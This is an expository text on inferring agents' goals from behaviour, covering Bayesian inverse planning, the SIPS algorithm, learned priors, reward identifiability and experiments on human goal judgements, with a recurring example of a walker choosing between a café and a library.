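*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that makes a mistake it can't undo. The agent is in a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, and each key can be used only once. It wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem.

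After that mistake, no plan that includes the observed actions leads to the blue gem. Ramírez and Geffner's formula treats the cost of a nonexistent plan as infinite, so it gives the true goal a likelihood of zero. A person watching would probably conclude that the agent wanted the blue gem but didn't think ahead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build that explanation into their model of the agent. The agent searches for a route, with a random limit on how many possible states it can examine, typically a few dozen in their main tests. The search favours states that look close to the goal, with some randomness. When the agent reaches the limit, it follows the best partial plan it has found. It plans again only when it reaches the end of that plan or ends up in an unexpected state. An agent that plans this way is fairly likely to waste a key on the nearest door if it wants the blue gem.

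To infer the goal, they use an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. It works as follows:

1. It starts with a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
2. When the agent moves, it extends any plan that has run out.
3. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted the new observation and less to the others.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it can discard weak guesses and copy strong ones. It can also try new goals, or revise a plan from around the point where its predictions went wrong.

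The total weight of the guesses that share a goal approximates that goal's posterior probability. The algorithm plans only as far as the agent has gone, so the observer doesn't need to solve the whole problem in advance.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten trajectories in the gem maze, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal as it moved. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with a method based on the softmax rule. In one trajectory, the agent picked up a key, then turned back for another that it needed to reach the blue gem. People and SIPS then switched to the blue gem, while the softmax method continued to favour the yellow one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the softmax rule gives too much probability to an agent simply undoing its earlier steps. The walker's turn at (2,1) causes a similar problem, but short-sighted planning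 is a less convincing explanation there because the walker knows the layout of the open grid.

They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's trajectory. The softmax method had a fixed limit on its advance calculations. A second version had an unrealistic advantage because it was given the test trajectories beforehand and concentrated its calculations on the states in them.

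| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Softmax method | Softmax method with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

SIPS did far better than the ordinary softmax method on every problem except the taxi, which has only 125 states. In the gem maze, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds. But the version with advance access overtook SIPS on all four problems by the later point. The inefficient trajectories in these tests also came from the same kind of limited planner that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. On trajectories from five human volunteers, SIPS ranked the true goal first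 at the later point in 79% of gem problems and 73% of block problems. So the model of limited planning still works reasonably well for people, at least in small puzzles.

### Learning from earlier behaviour

The methods so far start from general assumptions about efficiency. An observer who has watched the same agent before can also use its history.

The simplest way is to learn the prior. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, note that almost all work on goal recognition ignores the prior and treats every goal as equally likely. They count how often the agent has pursued each goal in past episodes and set

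P(G) = (k + C_G) / (k × number of goals + total count),

where C_G is the count for goal G. The number k adds a few imaginary episodes for every goal, so that a goal the agent has never pursued still has some chance.

If the walker went to the library on seven of the last ten mornings and to the café on three, then k = 1 gives the library a prior probability of 8/12 and the café 4/12. After her first three steps, the café's probability is 0.82 instead of 0.90. After five steps, the library is more probable, at 0.67. This happens to match the direction she is walking in, but the observer would have given the same answer before she left home.

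Gusmão and colleagues compute the likelihood from *landmarks*, facts that must become true on every route to a goal, such as holding the key to a locked room. The more of a goal's landmarks they observe, the higher its likelihood. They also tested priors learned from agents that pursued a favourite goal half the time. With 10% of the actions visible, these priors raised the share of problems in which the true goal ranked top from 62% to 80% in parcel delivery and from 22% to 44% in block-stacking.

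However, when every block-stacking action was visible, the learned prior reduced that share from 100% to 66%, possibly because of how it breaks ties. Without a prior, an average of 1.5 words tied for the top rank, and the result counted as correct if the true word was among them. A prior breaks such ties in favour of the words that the agent usually builds, which is wrong when the agent is building something else.

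A history can also show how an agent usually travels. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who can walk to the grocery store by going north then east, or east then north. Both routes take the same time, but she always goes north first because that way leads through a park. If she sets off east one day, she is probably going to work. A method that uses only distances would miss this, because the eastward steps fit both destinations equally well.

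GRAIL learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from recorded trajectories of agents pursuing that goal. The trajectories can be inefficient, as long as the inefficiency is typical. Elhadad and colleagues try three ways of learning the policies. The simplest is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state. To recognise the goal behind a new trajectory, GRAIL compares the observed actions with those each policy would have chosen, and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference. This requires no planning during recognition, but the score isn't a probability, so the observer can't use it to judge how sure to be.

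Suppose the walker always passes a fountain at (2,1) on her way to the library. A policy learned from those walks could predict all five of her steps, and her turn west would be evidence that she was going to the library all along. The softmax calculation treats the same detour as a series of mistakes.

Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on a small grid and on a simulated robot arm. On the grid, they compared it with GRAQL, which learns the best actions for each goal by trial and error. They measured performance with the F₁ score (maximum 1), which combines how often the method is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's instances it finds.

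- On a two-goal grid where agents always took a favourite shortest route, GRAIL scored 1.0 after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5.
- When agents made needless turns on the spot, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 with six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, against 0.57 for GRAQL.
- When agents took shortest paths without any such habits, GRAQL scored as well as or better than every version of GRAIL with two or four goals. One version of GRAIL led with six.
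- On the robot arm, with noisy movements and only 2% of the trajectory visible, GRAIL gained up to about 0.4 over a different trial-and-error method.

So imitation helps most when an agent has stable habits that a planner wouldn't predict. The largest gain came from a single grid that Elhadad and colleagues designed to show such a habit, and all the habits in their tests were artificial.

A model that learns habits also lacks the infants' ability to expect the circle to go straight once the barrier was gone. A policy trained only on the circle's positions would keep predicting the jump, because nothing in its training connected the jump with the barrier. Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL only in environments whose dynamics stayed the same.

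### Goals that are not on the list

All these methods need a list of candidate goals, and they assign probabilities or ranks only to the goals on it. If the walker had gone six squares south from her start, to a bakery the observer didn't know about, every step would have taken her further from both the café and the library. Each step would have had probability 1/8 under either goal, so the posterior would have stayed at 0.50 for each, even as it became clear that she wanted neither.

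As a precaution, the observer can add "something else" to the list of goals and assume that an agent pursuing it chooses each step at random. If the café, the library and "something else" have equal priors, the probability of "something else" after the six steps south would be 97%. The observer would then know that the list was probably missing a goal, but not which one.

A specific goal on the list can become probable despite a very low prior. Suppose the bakery lies straight to the south and has a prior of only 0.001, with the rest split evenly between the other two goals. Only a step south brings her closer to the bakery, so the softmax rule gives that step probability 1/2 if the bakery is her goal. After six steps south, the bakery's probability is about 80%. Bayes' rule can therefore handle long lists, but someone has to think to include the bakery, and the observer has to work out a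 plan or a policy for every goal added. GRAIL would also need recorded walks to the bakery. Elhadad and colleagues leave goals outside the list to future work.

People's possible goals have no obvious limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest describing them with a grammar, a small set of rules for combining simple parts into endlessly many goals. For example, "be at the café" has one part, and "be at the café with a library book" has two. A prior can cover all of these goals by giving half its probability to goals with one part, a quarter to goals with two, an eighth to goals with three, and so on, because these fractions sum to 1.

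No observer can check an endless list of goals, but what the agent has already done is a good source of candidates. SIPS uses this idea in a limited way by bringing back discarded goals close to the agent's latest state, though only from a fixed list. An open-ended method would propose new goals from the agent's partial results, then use inverse planning to remove those that don't fit how the agent reached those results.

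An observer of the lettered blocks can also start without a list of words. Once the agent has put A on top of Y, the observer might think of "ray", "say", "tray", "stay" and "stray", and consider only those five words instead of a whole dictionary. If the agent adds R next, "say" and "stay" become unlikely, because an efficient builder of either word would not have put R there. But if the agent put A on Y only to get A out of the way, all five words may be wrong, and the observer will have to propose new ones when the agent takes A off again.

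## Different goals behind the same behaviour

An observer with a complete list of possible goals and unlimited time to watch an agent may still be unable to tell which goal it has. Behaviour depends on what an agent wants, how it plans and what it believes, so agents with different goals can behave the same way if differences in their planning or beliefs offset the difference in goals. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Most results on identifiability are proofs, and most replies to them change a premise.

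### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose the observer knows the walker's whole policy, and knows that she plans perfectly and has the right map, but doesn't know her reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and they treat the size of this set as the main difficulty. The set always includes the reward function that gives zero to everything, because every policy is optimal under it. They suggest picking the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies, but they present this as a heuristic.

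The zero reward fits only because an indifferent agent can break ties in any way. Under the softmax rule, however, an indifferent walker takes each of her four possible steps with probability 1/4. With the same β as before, her steps along a shortest route to the café are at least 17 times as likely if she wants coffee as if she is indifferent. A few such walks are enough for an observer who assumes the softmax rule to reject the zero reward.

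Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding a constant to every reward, if the agent goes on collecting rewards for ever. But the walker stops collecting rewards when she reaches the café, so adding a constant can change her best policy. If the reward for each step is −1 and we add 2, it becomes 1. Without discounting, she would then do better to wander the streets for ever than to reach the café.

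*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state, and use it to adjust the reward for each move:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, and a stopping state has a potential of zero.

Take a town with only three states: home, a bench and the café, where the walk stops. Let γ be 0.9, and let R₁ give 10 for entering the café and nothing for anything else. If the bench has a potential of 10 and home has zero, the formula gives these rewards:

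| Move | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to bench | 0 | 9 |
| Stay on bench | 0 | −1 |
| Bench to home | 0 | −10 |
| Bench to café | 10 | 0 |

R₁ looks like a taste for coffee and R₂ like a taste for arriving at benches, but the best policy under both is to go to the bench and then on to the café. From home, this is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R₁ and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R₂. Along any route, the formula adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so only the starting state's potential remains. This changes the total for every route from the same start by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change except positive scaling is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

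To test whether the walker wants the coffee or the bench, suppose the town opens a lane straight from home to the café. Under both reward functions, the formula gives 10 for taking the lane and 9 for going past the bench, so she would skip the bench. By the counterfactual test for a goal, coffee is her goal in both cases, though under R₂ she receives most of its value early. Shaping can mislead anyone who infers an agent's goal from the biggest number in the reward function, but it doesn't give the walker a second goal.

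### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out, for several kinds of data, which changes to a reward function would stay hidden even if the observer had unlimited data of that kind. Besides shaping, they define *S′-redistribution*, which alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose the walker can take a bus that is equally likely to stop at the café or the library. If the café is worth 10 to her and the library 0, the bus is worth 5. It is also worth 5 if those values are 0 and 10, or 1,010 and −1,000, so her decision to take the bus can reveal only the average.

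Their main results, for a single environment with known dynamics and a known discount factor, are as follows.

| Unlimited data | Changes that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent that uses all of its best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Policy of a softmax agent with known β | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories of a softmax agent with known β | Shaping, S′-redistribution, and any change to moves the agent can never reach |
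| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, positive scaling, and any change to unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and any change to unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only changes to impossible moves |

An agent that makes mistakes is more informative about its goals than one that doesn't. A perfect planner's policy shows only which actions are best, while the policy of a softmax agent, which takes better actions more often, also shows how much worse the others are. A perfect planner's trajectories reveal even less than its policy, because they never reach most states. The rewards in those states could have almost any values that keep the agent's route optimal.

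Comparisons work similarly. Someone who always picks the better of two trajectories reveals their order, while someone who sometimes picks the worse one also reveals roughly how close the two are in value. Skalse and colleagues caution that estimating this closeness relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Comparing parts of trajectories exposes shaping because it is like asking the walker whether she would rather have the walk to the bench or the step into the café, which an observer who only watches her walk cannot do.

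Any reward function that fits the walker's policy is enough for acting well on her behalf in the same town, but not for predicting what she will do when circumstances change. If the bus starts stopping only at the library, a ride could be worth 0, 10 or −1,000 to her. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data don't distinguish reward functions that differ by S′-redistribution, the inferred reward function can imply any value for actions whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, as they do for someone going out for coffee.

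### Changing the environment

The natural remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first set aside the ambiguity that no experiment could remove, which they call *representational*. It includes the zero reward and the choice of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every environment they consider. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because it arises when a single environment doesn't give the agent a choice that would reveal its goals.

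Experiments can reduce this ambiguity. When the café is seven steps away and the library eight, the walker goes to the café, so if she likes the library more, the difference is worth less than one step to her. If a shortcut then puts the library seven steps away too and she goes there instead, the observer learns that she does like it more, by an amount worth between zero and one step. Smaller changes in distance would narrow this range further, and if each change halved it, ten would narrow it to about a thousandth of a step.

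Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions can remove all the experimental ambiguity with a small number of experiments. If only certain environments are available, repeatedly choosing the one expected to reveal the most does nearly as well as the best possible plan. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state it is in. Psychologists can come close to this kind of control with a mouse in a maze. Most observers of people can't change the environment and have to wait for it to change, as when roadworks close a street.

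Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain a similar result for agents that choose by a version of the softmax rule. They first give a formula for every reward function that fits a policy π in one environment:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The number λ sets how random the agent is, like 1/β. The function v gives each state's value to the agent, and the observer can choose it freely. Every choice of v produces a different reward function that fits the policy perfectly.

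One policy doesn't determine the rewards because there are more unknown rewards than independent numbers in the policy. A grid of 100 squares with four actions per square has 400 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, three per square, because the four probabilities in each square sum to 1. The missing 100 are the values v. Watching the same agent under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, provides another 300. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover the rewards up to a constant.

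A change in discounting can help distinguish R₁ from a shaped version of it. If the bench in the three-state town has a potential of −10 instead of 10, the move from home to the bench has a reward of −9, and the move from the bench to the café has a reward of 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth −9 + 18 = 9, the same as under R₁. If the walker is impatient one morning and her discount factor drops to 0.4, she goes under R₁, where the trip is worth 4, but stays at home under the shaped rewards, where it is worth −9 + 8 = −1.

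The method works only if the observer already knows that her discount factor has dropped to 0.4 and her rewards are the same on both mornings. If she stays at home because she doesn't want coffee that day, the observer will draw the wrong conclusion. A second environment may also be too similar to the first to help. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward remains ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward function in both.

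### An agent of unknown rationality

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's policy π completely and must find a pair for which p(R) = π.

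Far too many pairs qualify. For a walker who goes straight to the café, they include:

- a planner that always picks the best action, with a reward for coffee
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with an equal penalty for coffee
- a planner that returns this policy for every reward function, with a reward of zero for everything.

If a planner p and reward function R fit the agent's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Changing the environment doesn't distinguish the two pairs, because the worst action for −R is always the best action for R. If the town opens a lane to the café, a walker who wants coffee will take it, and so will one who hates coffee but always chooses the worst way to avoid it.

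The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because one goal would call for bringing her coffee and the other for pouring it away. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the helper's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Most people would dismiss the coffee-hater as a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this thought by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument against relying on simplicity has three steps:

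1. Any pair that fits also gives you the policy, since you only have to run the planner on the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy needs only a little extra code to become a planner that ignores its reward function and returns the policy. Adding a reward of zero costs almost nothing. This pair is therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.
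3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes little more than two minus signs. The coffee-hater is therefore about as simple as the coffee-lover.

"She takes the shortest route to coffee" is much shorter than a list of directions for every square in town, but the same short program also generates those directions. A planner that ignores rewards can contain the whole program, so we can use the short description without assuming that she wants anything. The difference in length is therefore not a good objection to the second step.

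The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, take little code. This restriction seems fair, since designing a language around the right pair requires already knowing which pair is right.

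They also conjecture that, for real people, the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A policy only has to record what each person would pay, but the right pair also has to specify how much of that price was a mistake, and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree on such matters, and their own opinions change. When psychologists argued for one answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational. This part of the argument is informal and has little force for a walker who makes no mistakes, though the problem with minus signs still applies to her in full.

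The reply is to make an explicit assumption about error. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a mistake, and argue that we can't infer them from behaviour alone. For example, the softmax rule requires β to be positive, but behaviour can't confirm this, because reversing the signs of β and all the values Q leaves the probability of every action unchanged. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions.

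A wrong assumption about how someone makes mistakes can leave an observer confident of the wrong goal. Suppose the walker sets out for the library every morning, smells coffee on the way, gives in and regrets it. An observer who treats each lapse as an independent slip with a one in four chance will calculate that ten in a row had a chance of about one in a million, and conclude that she prefers cafés to libraries. The observer could instead infer biases and preferences together, as Owain Evans and colleagues have done for biases such as short-sighted planning. This can work well if the right bias is among the candidates. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study more generally how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred preferences are wrong too, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the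 standard models.

### Walking to a closed café

Economists who follow Paul Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference* infer what people prefer from what they choose, assuming that they choose rationally. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Different combinations of belief and preference can lead to the same choice, so we can't infer the preference from the choice unless we already know the belief. For example, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her.

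The objection applies even to an agent who plans perfectly. Suppose the café closed last week, and the walker goes there anyway. If she hadn't heard, she probably wanted coffee. If she had, she must have gone for some other reason, such as meeting a friend outside. Let the prior be 0.7 that she wants coffee and 0.3 that she is meeting a friend, and suppose she would go there for coffee only if she thought the café was open. The posterior for coffee then depends heavily on the chance that she hadn't heard:

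| Chance that she hadn't heard | Probability that she wanted coffee |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 19% |

Her steps are identical in all three rows. Watching her more closely on the way wouldn't help to choose between them.

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also produce the same behaviour. A walker who wants a book, but whose map has the café and the library swapped, will walk to the café, just as someone who wants coffee and has a correct map would.

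Varying the environment isn't enough to solve this problem, because the agent also has to know about the change. If the walker hasn't noticed the new lane, the observer can't infer how much she wants coffee from her failure to use it. The observer needs evidence about her beliefs. A large "closed" sign opposite her front door would help, as would seeing her try the café's door and walk away annoyed. Interpreting this evidence still requires assumptions, for instance that she reads signs and believes them, but these are easier to defend than an unsupported guess about her beliefs.

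Another option is to assume competence. If she has lived in the town for years, she probably knows what happens when she goes to each place. That assumption is reasonable in familiar situations, but it may not be enough to predict what she would do in new ones.

### Predicting a competent agent in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer by assuming that an agent is competent. They treat the other two problems as solved, so the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs, and the observer can see how much utility Y, between 0 and 1, each outcome brings. The agent also has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what. They call the agent *grounded* if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of each action in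 the familiar environment. The observer doesn't know what the agent thinks causes those results.

Suppose the walker chooses each morning between the café and the library, and is either satisfied (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). She tends to enjoy the café when the street outside is quiet. The town now bans traffic, so the street will be quiet every day. If she thinks she enjoys the café because of the quiet, she will probably go. But the quiet days before the ban may usually have been Sundays, when the café has fresh pastries. If she thinks she enjoys the café because of the pastries, she may not go on a quiet Tuesday. Both explanations fit everything that she and the observer have seen.

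Let Δ be the *preference gap*, the utility she expects from the café minus the utility she expects from the library, once the street is always quiet. Bellot and colleagues show that

Δ ≥ P_café(quiet, Y = 1) + P_library(quiet, Y = 0) − 1.

The first probability is how often the street is quiet and she is satisfied on ordinary mornings when she goes to the café. The second is how often the street is quiet and she is not satisfied on ordinary mornings when she goes to the library. If they add up to more than 1, Δ is positive and the observer can be certain that she won't choose the library.

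The ban changes nothing on mornings when the street would have been quiet anyway, so her model has to agree with past experience on those mornings. On other mornings, her model could predict anything. In the worst case for the café, she would expect to be disappointed at the café and satisfied at the library on all those other mornings. Her expected utility would then be P_café(quiet, Y = 1) for the café and 1 − P_library(quiet, Y = 0) for the library. The bound is the café's expected utility minus the library's.

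For example, suppose the street is quiet on 80% of ordinary mornings, and that on quiet mornings the café satisfies her 90% of the time and the library disappoints her 60% of the time. The bound is 0.72 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.20, so she will go to the café. If the street is quiet on only half of ordinary mornings, the bound is 0.45 + 0.30 − 1 = −0.25, and the observer can't rule out the library. If it is quiet on half of mornings or fewer, whichever place she visits, the bound can't be positive, so the observer can be certain of her choice in a new situation only if that situation resembles most of the old ones.

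The bound also can't be improved, because whenever it fails to rule out an action, at least one world model that fits all the data would lead the agent to choose that action. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system learned from patients whose blood pressure varied, but another drug will now hold everyone's blood pressure at one level. They construct two world models that match the training data exactly. With blood pressure fixed, one predicts success rates of 80% for the first treatment and 20% for the second, and the other predicts 40% and 80%. The lower bounds on the preference gap are −0.4 in favour of the first treatment and −0.8 in favour of the second. Neither is positive, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

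Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the system's beliefs about its training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system doesn't maximise utility exactly, the bound has to exceed some positive threshold, instead of zero, before the observer can rule out an action. The system may also have learned to pursue a substitute goal that only correlates with the utility the observer sees. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy by the substitute, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about the substitute, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value.

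Data from several environments tighten the bounds on predictions, and so can knowledge of the causal structure, if the agent has it too. For example, if the observer and the walker both knew that the café's pastries were equally fresh every day, one of the rival explanations for her behaviour on Sundays would disappear. But the observer has to know what kind of change is coming. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the walker has been told only that something about the street will be different, no amount of past behaviour can rule out either the café or the library.

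## Goals that change during the behaviour

An agent's goal can also change while the observer is watching. The single-goal model rules this out, which is why it still gave the café and the library 0.50 each after the walker had turned back. An observer who thinks the walker may have changed her mind should give her latest steps more weight, but how much more depends on how often people change their minds.

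Baker and colleagues built a model around each of their three explanations for the woman who runs back down the street, and added a simple rule for comparison:

- The *single-goal model* (M1) is the familiar one, in which the agent pursues one goal until it gets there.
- The *changing-goal model* (M2) lets the goal change after any action, with probability γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)
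- The *subgoal model* (M3) gives the agent, with probability κ, a place to visit on the way to its final goal.
- The *last-move rule* (H) uses only the latest action. The agent probably wants whatever it has just moved towards.

The last-move rule is the changing-goal model with γ = 1, where the agent picks a goal at random before every step, possibly the same one again. Its earlier steps therefore give no information about its current goal. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) numbers M2 and M3 the other way round and uses γ for the chance of a change to a different goal. The calculation below also counts only changes to a different goal.

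### The walker changes her mind

Suppose that before every step except the first, the walker has a 0.25 chance of switching to her other goal. The observer can update the probability of each goal with a *forward recursion*, which builds each answer from the one before:

P(g_t | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(a_t | s_t, g_t) × Σ P(g_t | g_{t−1}) × P(g_{t−1} | a₁, …, a_{t−1})

Here a_t is her step at time t, s_t is the square she takes it from, and g_t is her goal at that time. The sum runs over the goals she could have had one step earlier, to allow for a possible change of goal. Multiplying by the first factor then updates the result on the new step, following Bayes' rule.

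After her first step east, the probability that she wants the café is 0.75. Before her second step, she could still want the café or have just switched to it from the library, so this probability is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. A step east is three times as likely if she wants the café, so her second step raises the probability to (3 × 0.625) / (3 × 0.625 + 0.375) = 0.83. The table gives the probability that she wants the café throughout her walk.

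| Step | Before the step, allowing for a switch | After the step | Single-goal model | Last-move rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| east | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| north | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| west | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| west | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After five steps the library has a probability of 0.81, which is much closer to what most people watching would think. The step north lowers the café's probability from 0.83 to 0.67, even though it fits both goals equally well, because she has had another chance to change her mind. Her turn west has a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.15 under the single-goal model. Her whole path has a probability of about 0.0016, twice what it had under a fixed goal and more than the 0.0010 it would have if she moved at random.

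The answer depends on the chance of switching, which the observer has to supply. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the final probability that the goal is the library would be 0.68.

An observer can also use her later steps as evidence of what she wanted at an earlier one. This takes a *backward pass*, which calculates how probable the later steps are for each goal she could have had at the earlier step. At her step north, the café has a probability of 2/3 and the library 1/3, based on the steps up to that point. But the two steps west that follow are twice as likely if she already wanted the library, so in hindsight the two goals are equally probable. The probabilities in hindsight that she wanted the café at each of the five steps are 0.81, 0.78, 0.50, 0.22 and 0.19. She most probably wanted coffee for the first two steps and the library for the last two, but the observer can't tell whether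 she switched just before the step north or just after it.

### Judging circles in a maze

Baker and colleagues compared all four models with people's judgements in three experiments. The table gives each model's average correlation with those judgements. They calculated the correlations by cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it, so that an extra parameter is not an automatic advantage.

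| Model | Judging the goal during the movement | Judging it in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first experiment used 99 different animations of a small circle moving through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The experimenters told the 16 participants that the circles were intelligent aliens. Each grid had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two against it. The changing-goal model fitted best, with β = 2.0 and γ = 0.25.

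The four models made similar predictions for most of the animations. Their predictions differed mainly when the wall had a gap and the circle went round the wall anyway. An agent heading for B would have saved time by going through the gap, so the detour was evidence for A. Just past the wall, the circle's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The last-move rule didn't predict this preference because it didn't take the detour into account. If the circle then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, while the single-goal model still favoured A. People seem to remember old evidence but let a clear new movement override it.

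The second experiment used 16 new participants and 95 animations based on the same paths. After participants watched a complete path, the experimenters marked an earlier point on it and asked which goal the alien had in mind there. Under the single-goal and subgoal models, the answer is the same for every point on a path, because both assume the final goal was there from the start. People's answers varied from point to point, and the changing-goal model fitted them best, this time with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.65.

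The low score for subgoals may partly depend on how one builds the model. Baker and colleagues' 2007 subgoal model had a correlation of 0.78 on a task of the same design, still well below the 0.95 they reported for changing goals.

### Subgoals and finished errands

A person who walks a few streets out of her way when going home may only be wandering. If she detours to the same corner every day, she is probably stopping there for groceries. The evidence is stronger if she also passes that corner on her way home from the doctor's. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way.

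Twenty-three participants watched a circle travel to a single marked goal. In some conditions its path bent around a wall. In others it made a detour that no wall explained, passing through the same square each time. After each of the four examples in a condition, participants saw two possible paths from a new starting point, one direct and one through that square, and rated which the circle was more likely to take.

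The subgoal model predicted participants' ratings almost perfectly, with β = 5.0 and κ = 0.6. Participants expected the indirect path when the detours had no other explanation, and more strongly when the detours were longer and when they had seen more of them. The single-goal model always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal model erred in the opposite direction, because it attributed each detour to an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes in future.

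The walker example shows why one detour isn't enough. Suppose she goes east, east and north to (2,1), then turns west and walks on to the library. If she meant to visit (2,1) first, the softmax rule gives her first three steps probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/2. The third is higher because only a step north brings her closer to (2,1) from the square below it. If she wanted only the library, the probabilities are 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8, so the subgoal makes the three steps together 12 times as likely.

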